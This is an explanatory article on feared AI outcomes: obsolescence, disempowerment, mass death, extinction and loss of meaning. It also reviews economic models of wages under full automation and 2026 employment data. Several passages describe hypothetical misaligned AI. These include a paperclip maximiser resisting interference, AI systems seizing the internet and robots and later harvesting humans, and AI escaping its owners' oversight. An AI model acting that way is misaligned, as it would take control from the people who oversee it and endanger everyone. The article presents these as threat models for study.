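# Worst-case AI outcomes: human obsolescence, mass extermination and the loss of human culture and meaning

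## What are the worst outcomes people fear from AI, and how do they differ?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines that do things that otherwise require human thought, such as writing, planning, programming or steering a car. Writers and engineers have worried about the consequences since the nineteenth century, long before such machines existed. Some fear that machines will leave most people without work, income or a say in their own future. Others fear mass death, either because people will use AI to kill or because they will lose control of it. A less dramatic worry is that everybody will live comfortably but nothing they do will matter.

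These fears need different evidence, and someone can reasonably hold one and reject the rest, so it helps to define the outcomes separately.

Obsolescence means that machines can do everything people do, as well and more cheaply, so that no institution depends on people. It need not be a catastrophe. For example, the citizens of a small country where machines do all the work could still be rich and govern themselves if they owned the machines in common and voted on how to share the output.

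Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to influence what happens to them and to the world, whether or not anyone dies. People can be disempowered without becoming obsolete. For example, a dictator whose AI systems read every message could make organised opposition impossible while still needing millions of people to drive lorries and pick fruit. Disempowerment can also happen without a dictator, as AI replaces people step by step in the economy, government and culture, a process called gradual disempowerment.

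Mass death leaves survivors. If a small group used AI to design a virus that killed one person in five, there would be a shortage of nurses, farmers and electricians, and the survivors' labour would probably be worth more. Mass killing is a narrower term that means the deliberate killing of large numbers of defenceless people outside combat. A famine after a war is mass death, but it is mass killing only if someone meant the victims to starve.

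Extinction is the death of every human being. Killing 99% of eight billion people would fall far short of extinction, since eighty million would remain, about the population of Germany. Extinction could also happen without any killing. If births stopped everywhere, the last people would die of old age roughly a century later, possibly in comfort and still in charge of their own affairs.

Loss of meaning would occur if everyone survived but art, emotion, relationships or a sense of purpose lost their value. A composer might keep her income, vote and health but still give up composing because everyone she knows prefers music that a machine writes for them in seconds.

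Any of these outcomes could lead to another, and much of the dispute about AI is over whether it would. For instance, a government that no longer needs its people's labour might stop feeding them, but that claim needs a separate argument from the claim that AI will replace their labour.

### Misaligned AI, superintelligence and takeover

A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ seriously from those its developers intended. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and human extinction, Burden (2023) calls a system aligned when it acts on somebody's values, whether those of one person, an organisation or all of humanity. By this definition, an AI that faithfully helps a general destroy a city is aligned with the general. Better alignment alone would therefore do nothing to prevent outcomes in which people use AI to kill others.

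The standard illustration of misalignment comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI with the task of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it resists anyone who tries to interfere, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. The system is working correctly, but its goal left out everything else people care about.

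Bostrom's AI is also a superintelligence, meaning that it far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for expecting one. Designing machines is a mental task, so a machine that was better at it than any human could design a still better machine, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument assumes that each new machine can find a better design, and Burden classes it and the other early writing on the subject as speculation.

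In an AI takeover, misaligned AI seizes effectively all power from humans. This can happen without human extinction. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman describe a fictional scenario in which two AI systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots. A minority of humans side with them, and a large part of humanity dies in the global war that follows. The survivors lead pleasant, entertaining lives under AI rule, and many fall in love with AI companions. The systems later harvest the remaining people as fuel and building material, but only once robots can run the whole economy. Until then, the scenario involves mass death and disempowerment but not extinction.

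The table lists the main scenarios. One involves industrial expansion, the very rapid growth of machine-run mines, factories and power plants, which could make the Earth unliveable as a side effect.

| Who or what causes the harm | Does anyone intend it? | Who survives | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers and governments that switch to cheaper machine labour | They intend the savings, not the harm | Everyone, at least at first | Wages, and the bargaining power that came with them |
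| Institutions that hand decisions to AI one by one | No | Everyone, at least at first | Human influence over the future |
| Rulers or a small elite in control of AI | Yes | The elite and those it spares | Most people's lives |
| States whose automated armies escalate a conflict | They intend to fight, not to kill everyone | Some people, or very few | Lives on both sides, and perhaps civilisation |
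| A company or small group with an AI-designed pathogen | Yes, though its aim may be limited | Perhaps those with a vaccine, perhaps nobody | Most or all lives |
| Misaligned AI that takes over | No human does | Anyone the AI keeps alive, or nobody | Human control, and possibly every life |
| Industrial expansion | No | Few people or nobody | A liveable Earth |
| Births that fall and never recover | Usually not | Nobody, in the end | The species, without any killing |
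| Machines that make better art and better company | No | Everyone | The value of human work, love and purpose |

### Two ways of sorting the futures

Critch and Tsimerman wrote their taxonomy because people who hear that AI might cause human extinction tend to ask, "But how?" They divide "omnicide", events that kill all or almost all humans, into five categories: unintentional omnicide, and omnicide intended by states, institutions, individuals or AI. An event that fits several categories goes in the first that fits, in the order listed.

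Each category has its own story. In the unintentional one, robots gain legal rights and become most of the world's producers, consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels then pays better than growing food, and most of the remaining humans starve. In the story about states, armies of drones have fixed "red lines". Each side's drones overreact to a border violation, the overreaction crosses a further line, and leaders who want to back down look weak. In the third story, robotics companies go to war with their own governments, and one company releases a pathogen while holding back a vaccine as a bargaining chip, but the bargaining fails. In the story about individuals, terrorists practise in a simulated world until they have removed every flaw from their plan. The AI story is the takeover described above.

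The five categories are logically exhaustive, but that doesn't tell us how likely any of them is. Critch and Tsimerman use "intentional" broadly, borrowing the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a plan to kill some people makes the whole resulting death toll intentional. The drone war therefore counts as intentional, although no government in it wanted to wipe out humanity. Because killing "almost all" people is enough to qualify, the taxonomy does not separate extinction from a disaster with survivors. Critch and Tsimerman acknowledge that it also leaves out falling births, so blocking all five routes would be necessary for human survival but not sufficient.

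Another classification grew out of a complaint about numbers. People who argue about AI like to ask each other for a "p(doom)", short for probability of doom. One critic of the habit, who used to answer 12% in private, objects that the figure covers outcomes with different causes and different moral weight, and so makes people appear to agree when they don't. The critic splits doom into seven layers:

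1. Machines become better company, better artists and better leaders than people, and human social life withers.
2. The hoped-for age of plenty and very long lives never comes, and people get by on whatever minimum the system allows them.
3. Wars with cheap autonomous weapons use people up faster than births replace them, while states put their money into machines.
4. A successor, meaning an AI or AI civilisation that replaces humanity and carries on after it, wipes humans out.
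5. An AI with a worthless goal turns everything into the equivalent of paperclips.
6. A burst of rapid invention turns up some technology, most plausibly a biological one, that can end civilisation.
7. AI keeps people alive and torments them.

The critic thinks something like the third layer is the most likely. Weapons and workers that are cheaper than humans would be enough to bring it about, so a treaty against superintelligence would not prevent it. The critic puts the paperclip outcome below 1% and regards the fourth layer as much less bad than the fifth, because successors might have lives of some worth. These are one person's guesses, but the argument for splitting up the probability of disaster does not depend on them. That probability is little help in choosing a policy until we know what is supposed to go wrong. For example, someone in 1900 who gave a 20% chance of disaster from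 the greenhouse effect would not have been committed to banning engines or locking them up in state facilities.

Defenders of p(doom) reply that it quickly shows whether someone takes the danger seriously at all, and it probably does. Learning more than that requires asking about a specific outcome, preferably with a date, such as the chance that every human will be dead by 2100.

Critch and Tsimerman sort deaths by whose intention led to them, and they leave out diminished social lives, disappointed hopes and torment. The seven layers include these harms but don't distinguish killings by governments from killings by companies, which anyone trying to prevent either would need to do.

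### Where the fears came from

Almost all of these fears predate modern AI. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed by a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, Samuel Butler applied the idea of evolution to machines and concluded that people were creating their own successors. He expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and to live comfortably enough, since the machines would need people to feed, repair and build them. He saw that this safeguard would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, which he thought remote. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. It is hard to know how seriously to take him. In *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, a letter to Charles Darwin, he explained that the chapter on machines in his novel *Erewhon* was only meant to show how a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition.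 But his point about machines' dependence on people holds up even if he was joking.

Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which premiered in 1921, took the word "robot" from the Czech for forced labour and used it for artificial workers of flesh and blood. Two disasters are already under way before the revolt that most people remember. Babies are no longer being born, and a doctor at the robot factory links this to people having become superfluous. Governments have also bought robots as soldiers, and a newspaper reports that these have killed more than 700,000 citizens, evidently on their commander's orders. The robots later command one another to kill all mankind, preserve the factories and railways, and return to work. In Čapek's account, nobody stops making robots in time because shareholders want dividends, governments want bigger armies, and robots are convenient.

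The mathematician Norbert Wiener brought the subject from theatre into engineering. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, a passage from his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) pointed out that no wage a labourer can live on is low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected computers to undercut routine brainwork in the same way. Skilled scientists and administrators might keep their jobs, but the average person would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. Wiener warned American trade union officials, who were sympathetic but did not know what to do about it.

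Twelve years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) turned to a different danger. He answered people who had dismissed Butler by saying that a machine can only do what its makers put into it. Programs that played draughts (checkers) could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. A machine may also act too fast for anyone to see the mistake and step in. He gave the example of a program that learns to fight from war games. If the scoring differs from what the country really wants, the program may win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire, which is an early form of the problem of misaligned AI.

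The roboticist Hans Moravec accepted much of the forecast and was fairly cheerful about it. In *Mind Children* (1988), he foresaw a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He thought of the machines as descendants, and later advised people to give them every advantage and bow out once humans could no longer contribute, preferably after a comfortable retirement.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found none of this comforting. His essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) quotes a passage from Moravec's later book *Robot* describing how robot industries would compete with each other for matter, energy and space until humans could not afford the necessities of life. Moravec acknowledged that governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output.

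Joy also quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but could not dismiss his reasoning. Kaczynski assumes that machines will do all work better than people, and describes very different outcomes that could follow. If the machines also make the decisions, society may come to depend on them so heavily that switching them off would be suicide. If a small elite keeps control, it may exterminate everyone else, lower the birth rate until they die out, or look after them like domestic animals, with hobbies to fill the time. Joy's own main worry was that engineered organisms and robots might copy themselves, and that knowledge alone could then let one person do enormous damage. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had required rare materials and protected information.

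### What AI agents and robots can do in December 2026

AI agents are programs that work towards a goal through a long series of steps on a computer. They now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, working alone or in large teams. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, do a growing share of the research there, and have proved theorems that people had been unable to prove for decades. They do best when a proof checker, software test or similar tool can check their answers. They are less dependable on open-ended tasks, and people still set the goals, steer much of the work and take responsibility for the results. Developers have only imperfect methods for keeping agents to their intended aims and for noticing when they depart from them.

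Robots have not come as far. Driverless taxis carry passengers in a number of cities, and factories and warehouses use robots for repetitive work. General-purpose robots, which could walk into an unfamiliar house or workshop and do whatever the people there do, are not yet common, although Critch and Tsimerman have them arriving from 2027 in their story about starvation. People still run the mines, build the chip factories, repair the power lines and replace failed parts in data centres. No AI could yet keep its own hardware supplied and working for long without these workers, a dependence that Butler thought would keep machines kind.

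## Could AI leave most people with no economic use?

Building and running machines still takes miners, electricians and technicians, who can charge for their work because nothing else does it as cheaply. The economic fear about AI is that machines will do almost every job at least as cheaply as people can.

### Why a machine's cost caps a wage

Suppose an insurance company pays a clerk $25 an hour to process claims, and a machine that does the job equally well costs $4 an hour to rent and run. The company saves $21 an hour by using the machine. If it is slow to switch, a competitor can switch first and charge lower premiums. The clerk could keep her job by accepting $4, but no employer has a reason to pay her more. Wiener reasoned the same way about labourers and steam shovels.

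The cap can be higher than it looks. If the machine makes mistakes that cost $10 an hour to fix, the clerk can earn up to $14. If demand for machines outruns supply, their rental price rises, and so does the cap. An AI that needed $2,000 of computing power an hour to do a surgeon's work would be little threat to surgeons' pay. The pessimistic argument therefore holds only if machines are cheap as well as capable, and cheap compared with the things people have to buy, such as food.

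### How a person can keep a job and still go hungry

The principle of comparative advantage suggests that people will always have something useful to do, even if machines become better at everything, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will pay for food. Economists often cite this principle in response to the fear that machines will leave people with no useful work. Two parties can both gain from trade if each does the work for which it gives up least, even when one of them is better at all of it.

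In a hypothetical economy with two goods, repairs and food, growing a day's food for one person takes some labour and the use of one plot of land.

| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs in an hour | 1 | 10 |
| Days' worth of food in an hour, given enough land | 0.5 | 10 |

The machine is better at both jobs. But in the time it takes to do one repair, the machine could produce a whole day's food, while a person could produce only half a day's food in the time they need for a repair, so the person has a comparative advantage in repairs. If a machine costs $10 an hour, each of its repairs costs $1. A person can therefore earn $1 an hour doing repairs, or $8 in an eight-hour day. A day's food costs $1 in machine time plus the rent on the plot. If the rent is $2, the food costs $3, which the worker can afford.

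Now suppose machines multiply and their owners want land for solar panels and data centres. Rent rises to $20 a plot, so a day's food costs $21. Assume machines still cost $10 an hour because cheaper hardware offsets more expensive electricity. The worker keeps her comparative advantage and still finds eight hours of work, but the $8 she earns no longer buys enough to eat. Growing her own food would not help, because she would have to pay the same rent for a plot.

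In this example, the worker can't afford food because the rent on land has risen. Had the rent stayed at $2, she could still have afforded it, however many machines there were. Who owns the land matters just as much. If the worker owned one plot, she could rent it out for $20, add her $8 in wages, buy her food and have $7 left.

### Three models of full automation

Economists who model full automation usually assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning technology that can do every kind of work people do. They disagree about what else is scarce.

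Matthew Barnett makes the case about land in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. In his model, output equals A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1. AGIs count as extra labour, and the wage equals the extra output from one more worker.

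How far AGI lowers wages depends on which other inputs grow along with labour. In an illustrative case where AGIs multiply the labour supply by a thousand, everything else stays fixed and labour's exponent is 0.6, wages fall by 94%. Barnett considers this case too simple, since AGIs would also build factories and do research. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, only land stays fixed and land's exponent is 0.1, wages fall by half. Doubling productivity (A) would then restore them.

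Barnett thinks better technology could keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AGIs would lower wages. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages stopped falling at subsistence because workers starved, which made labour scarcer. AGIs need only energy, so they could keep working for wages too low to keep a person alive.

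Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. The argument from physical limits does little to support those dates, because it shows only that growth must slow within the next 30,000 years. Barnett accepts that the limits are still far off.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model work as a list of small tasks, ordered by how much computing each one takes. Machines take over the tasks that need the least computing first. This can raise wages because the tasks complement each other. A restaurant with very fast cooking robots, for example, needs more waiters. But as the list of human tasks shrinks, displaced workers crowd into those that are left. Wages then depend on how fast investment grows compared with automation. If investors build machines fast enough, the remaining human work stays in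 short supply and pays well.

Korinek and Suh simulated several versions of this race. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep pace. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated, while growth eventually reaches 18% a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In another version, a burst of automation leaves many hard tasks unautomated, and wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year.

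"Collapse" here means that a worker ends up earning the same as the equivalent amount of machinery. With the numbers Korinek and Suh chose, that is about 36% of the starting wage, so someone on $60,000 would drop to about $21,000. This would be a terrible loss, but the worker would not starve at today's food prices. The outlook worsens when they add a fixed resource, such as minerals, whose owners receive a tenth of all income. Wages then peak after about ten years even with slow automation.

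*We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that enough computing power, or compute, can eventually do any job, and that compute grows without limit. Under these assumptions, AI ends up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, which is work the economy can't grow without, such as producing energy. The economy can grow without supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. People may have some of that work to themselves, but only because they do it for less than the compute would cost. No wage can exceed the value of the compute that would replace the worker. As compute grows and the workforce does not, labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

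By Restrepo's figures, all existing computers together can perform about 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain can perform 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the low figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, computers would match the brains in about 16 years. This is only a rough guide, because an AI may need far less computing to process a claim than a clerk's whole brain performs.

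Restrepo also concludes that total wages would be higher than in a world without AI, because otherwise workers could set up a zone without AI and carry on as before. This argument fails if land is scarce, since the workers would have to outbid those who want it for AI. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy. Restrepo adds that wages and land rents combined would still rise, though the gain could go to landowners.

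Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain from full automation. Their paper, *Discussion*, replies to Restrepo, who compares full automation with no automation. But today's workers already benefit from a great deal of machinery, and they could lose if machines took over the rest of the work. Thompson and colleagues point out that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

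| Model | Growth | Scarce resources | Work left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Fast until technology nears its physical limits | Land and energy | Some, while customers prefer or trust people more | May rise for years, then fall below subsistence |
| Korinek and Suh | Depends on the pace of automation and investment | None at first; minerals in an extension | None that machines can't do, unless society reserves some jobs | Fall to what a machine earns |
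| Restrepo | Follows the growth of compute | Compute and human skill | Some supplementary work | Higher in total than without AI, but a vanishing share of income |

All three models allow people to go on working. None supports the claim that comparative advantage will keep wages rising along with the economy.

### Are people like horses?

The United States had about 26.5 million horses around 1920 and 6.7 million in 2023, a fall of three-quarters. Horses were as strong as before, but tractors and lorries did the same work for less than the cost of feed and stabling, so owners bred fewer horses. Most remaining horses are used for riding, racing and showing, where customers specifically want a horse.

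The comparison between people and horses is fair as an account of wages. A horse's feed was in effect its wage, and once engines could do horses' work, horses had no new work to move into. People have always found new work so far, but AGI by definition could do that work too.

The comparison with horses is a much worse guide to what would happen to people themselves. Unlike horses, whose numbers were decided by humans, people own houses, farms, shares and pensions, and choose whether to have children. They can also vote to tax the owners of machines and share out the money, though they might not keep that power. Despite the bleak forecast for wages, Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare for similar reasons, but warns that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

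Companies need customers, but that gives them less reason to keep employing people than is commonly argued. Each company gains by cutting its own wage bill, whatever the others do, and companies can sell to governments, to one another and to the people who own the machines. Someone with no income can buy little, so the comparison with horses is most worrying for people who own nothing but their labour and live under governments that would not support them.

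### New jobs, and jobs that need a person

Past machines destroyed many jobs without causing permanent mass unemployment. They made goods cheaper, and people spent the savings on other things that workers had to produce. The French Treasury paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes AI as both displacing workers and creating demand for them in the same way, and concludes that the net effect is still uncertain.

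In the model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income settles at about 40% if automation creates no new tasks for people, and at about 60% if new tasks balance those lost. Average pay can rise even if labour's share falls, though some workers could still lose. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes that the US labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and estimates that further automation would cut the share again but raise average wages, because output would grow by more than enough to compensate.

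*Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the US could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, with much of the growth in healthcare, construction and management. About 11 million workers might have to change occupation.

These forecasts are plausible while machines can do only part of what people do, but they are a poor guide to full automation. As Korinek and Suh point out, a new job is usually a new combination of old tasks. Writing instructions for AI systems was a new occupation a few years ago, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and trying again. If a machine can already do each of those tasks, it can compete for the new job from the first day.

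Jobs that customers want a human to do are a better defence. Thompson and colleagues argue that a robot that ran 100 metres in five seconds would not put sprinters out of work, because spectators care about human effort. Korinek and Suh use "nostalgic jobs" to mean work that society reserves for people even though machines could do it, and suggest priests and judges as examples. They find that wages could keep growing after full automation becomes possible if there are enough of these jobs.

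Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a vastly better AI doctor for lack of it. Most would not, because they mainly want the child to get well. But someone who goes to confession or visits a friend wants a person to be there. A machine can't supply that at any price, so the wage cap doesn't apply in such cases.

This kind of work would not have to be a large part of the economy. If AI made the US economy ten times as large as in 2019, spending just 5.8% of income on work that only people can do would pay workers as much in total as they earned in 2019. How evenly they shared it would depend on the work. Millions of people can watch the same footballer, but a carer can look after only a few people at a time, so demand for human care would support many more workers than demand for sport.

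People's reluctance to trust AI is a weaker protection for human workers. Barnett expects people to be slow to let AI manage companies or govern, which would leave some work for human managers until the systems had proved reliable. After that, only laws or a preference for humans would protect those jobs.

### What the employment figures show in 2026

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could do. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, while employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%.

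Young workers fared worse. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a shortfall of 15% a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay has hardly changed.

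AI is a plausible cause of the declines in young workers' employment. The declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them, and they remain when technology firms are excluded. But the gap shrinks after adjusting for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their own summary of the research, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) describe the results as patterns, not as estimates of what AI caused.

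*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, similarly reports that among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

Hiring has slowed similarly in France. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, combined administrative records of hiring and departures with a survey of firms' use of AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures for people aged 21 to 29. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI, or about 75,000 a year. They fell by 7.5% even in the least exposed occupations, which suggests that something besides AI was partly responsible. But departures from permanent jobs also fell more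 in the exposed occupations, by 23% against 6%. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

The largest estimate, a shortfall of 1.5 million American white-collar jobs, comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which compared white-collar employment with its pre-pandemic trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers never filled most of the missing jobs. A comparison with a trend cannot identify the cause, and the explanations in the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) include both automation and companies correcting for excessive hiring during the pandemic.

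All this is very far from obsolescence. The missing white-collar jobs amount to about 1% of American employment. Even among the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations, employment is at about 90% of its November 2022 level, and experienced workers are faring about as well as before.

Healthy overall figures for jobs and pay are weak evidence that obsolescence won't come later. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages rise at first, so the early years would look much like ordinary growth. Falling pay among experienced workers would be a more worrying sign, especially if those who lost their jobs could find only work that machines already did more cheaply.

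## What happens to people's rights and power when no one needs them?

People who lose their jobs keep the right to vote, and a rich country could support citizens who do no work at all, but the worry is that this support would not last. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments have also always needed people to run them, which gives those in charge a reason to keep the population healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If AI takes over the work, that need ends, and Kulveit and colleagues expect deliberate steering to weaken as well.

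Companies, officials and voters can each make choices that suit them at the time but together leave people with less influence than anyone intended. This can happen without any AI plotting against people and without a sudden advance in technology.

### How people could lose influence over the economy

In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and most income still goes to workers. Most of the economy is therefore people making things for other people. Someone who wants a coffee can reliably buy one because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn a living. She can pay for it because she does useful work herself. If machines did all the work, she would have no wages to spend.

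Managers would hand over decisions as well as tasks, because a firm that waits for a person to approve every investment is slower than one that lets AI decide. Employers who hire people must pay payroll taxes and obey minimum-wage and safety laws, while few comparable rules apply to AI. Once students and companies expect machines to take over an occupation, they have less reason to spend money on training for it, so people fall behind sooner than they otherwise would. Strikes lose their force when a company can run without the strikers, and boycotts lose theirs when customers have little money to withhold.

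Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe version of the outcome. In the mild version, people get richer, but the economy grows much faster than their incomes. If household incomes doubled while output grew twentyfold, households' share of output would fall to a tenth of its earlier level, and most production would be for someone or something else. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and suppliers stop maintaining the farms and transport that people rely on. People could then lack food even though entertainment, including wonderful virtual worlds, might still be very cheap.

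The money that households no longer received would still legally belong to somebody. If a few thousand owners decided how to spend it, inequality would be extreme, but people would still run the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners could lose control too, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for them to oversee. Whether they would depends on how faithfully AI systems pursue their owners' aims when nobody is checking, which economic arguments alone can't settle.

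### How people could lose influence over the state

Governments have needed people to pay taxes, fight, keep order and carry out the law. A state that needs skilled workers and motivated soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies where investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy two generations later. If most tax revenue came from companies that employ hardly anyone, a government would lose little revenue by closing schools.

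Rulers' dependence on soldiers and police may matter more. Even a dictator has to avoid angering them, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Drones and automated surveillance could remove that restraint, and could also help a government stop a protest before it starts. Commanders may buy such systems without intending to use them for repression. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will replace human operators simply because AI is faster, possibly cheaper and free from human limitations.

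The same could happen in the civil service. AI officials would be quick and consistent, and if their superiors could control them, they would not take bribes or build a following of their own. Elections might continue as before, but politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Citizens might need AI to understand the answers.

People who are losing influence over the economy would naturally turn to the state for help, and people who are losing influence over the state would turn to their economic power. Kulveit and colleagues think each loss makes the other harder to resist. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying against restrictions, as tobacco companies did for decades. A government that depends on those companies' taxes has reason to listen. AI-made news and entertainment could also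 sway what voters ask for.

Suppose voters get the government to tax the machines and pay everyone a monthly income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend on the government for money, while it no longer depends on them for taxes. A government that wanted to quiet a rebellious city could suspend payments to its residents.

This argument has gaps. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues also can't say how much of a government's good behaviour comes from needing people and how much from elections, law and decency. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom neither work nor fight, partly because pensioners vote and partly because workers expect to grow old. Under full automation, everyone would be in much the same position as a pensioner and would still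 have a vote. We don't know whether votes would still constrain a state that doesn't depend on the voters' work.

### The intelligence curse

The closest thing to a test comes from countries that live on resource rents, which are income from owning a valuable resource, such as oil, that takes few workers to produce. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI able to replace human labour would be more like oil than a steam engine or a computer. Such AI takes a lot of capital to develop, a few companies and states are likely to control it, and it would earn money without a large workforce.

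According to Drago and Laine, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, or because they can threaten the organisation's hold on power. An oil-rich ruler has less reason to look after people and can get by spending only enough to move the oil to the port. The "intelligence curse" is the same loss of incentive when the income comes from AI. Drago and Laine use it to answer the claim that some jobs are safe because customers want a human. Parents may well prefer human teachers, but someone still has to fund the schools.

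They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop other industries, and even an oil state needs some people as workers, officials and soldiers. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

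Oil income doesn't always lead to neglect. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had autocratic rulers, and each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers paid for welfare when a credible threat of revolt made them think they had to do so to stay in power. A government with automated surveillance and armed drones would have much less to fear from a revolt, and so less reason to pay for welfare.

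In most large oil exporters, the government sells the oil itself, whereas AI profits go first to private companies. A government that depended on taxing a handful of AI companies would have to keep them happy, and those companies could gain the influence that workers had lost. The government might instead take over the companies, which would make it much more like an oil state.

### Does oil money weaken democracy?

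Scholars of Middle Eastern oil states used to say there was "no representation without taxation". In this theory, people who pay taxes demand a say in how the government spends them, but a ruler with oil money can avoid that demand by keeping taxes low and handing out benefits. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) reviews the evidence and finds strong support for the claim that oil helps autocracies survive. Between 1960 and 2008, no autocracy with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico made a lasting transition to democracy. A field experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers also provides some direct evidence about taxes. A "taxation" treatment led people to monitor their officials more closely, but a "windfall" treatment did not.

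But Saudi Arabia might have been an absolute monarchy even without oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to get around this problem by following each country over time, using records going back as far as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and many of their calculations suggested the opposite.

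*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that oil's effect depends on the period. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies took most of the income from oil outside the West. Then governments nationalised the industry. From 1940 to 1980, autocracies with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, autocracies without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. This timing fits the theory well, because the effect appears once the money reaches the government.

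Oil and dictatorship might be linked because dictatorships pump more oil, and not because oil promotes dictatorship. Ross thinks this is unlikely, since companies explore less in badly governed countries.

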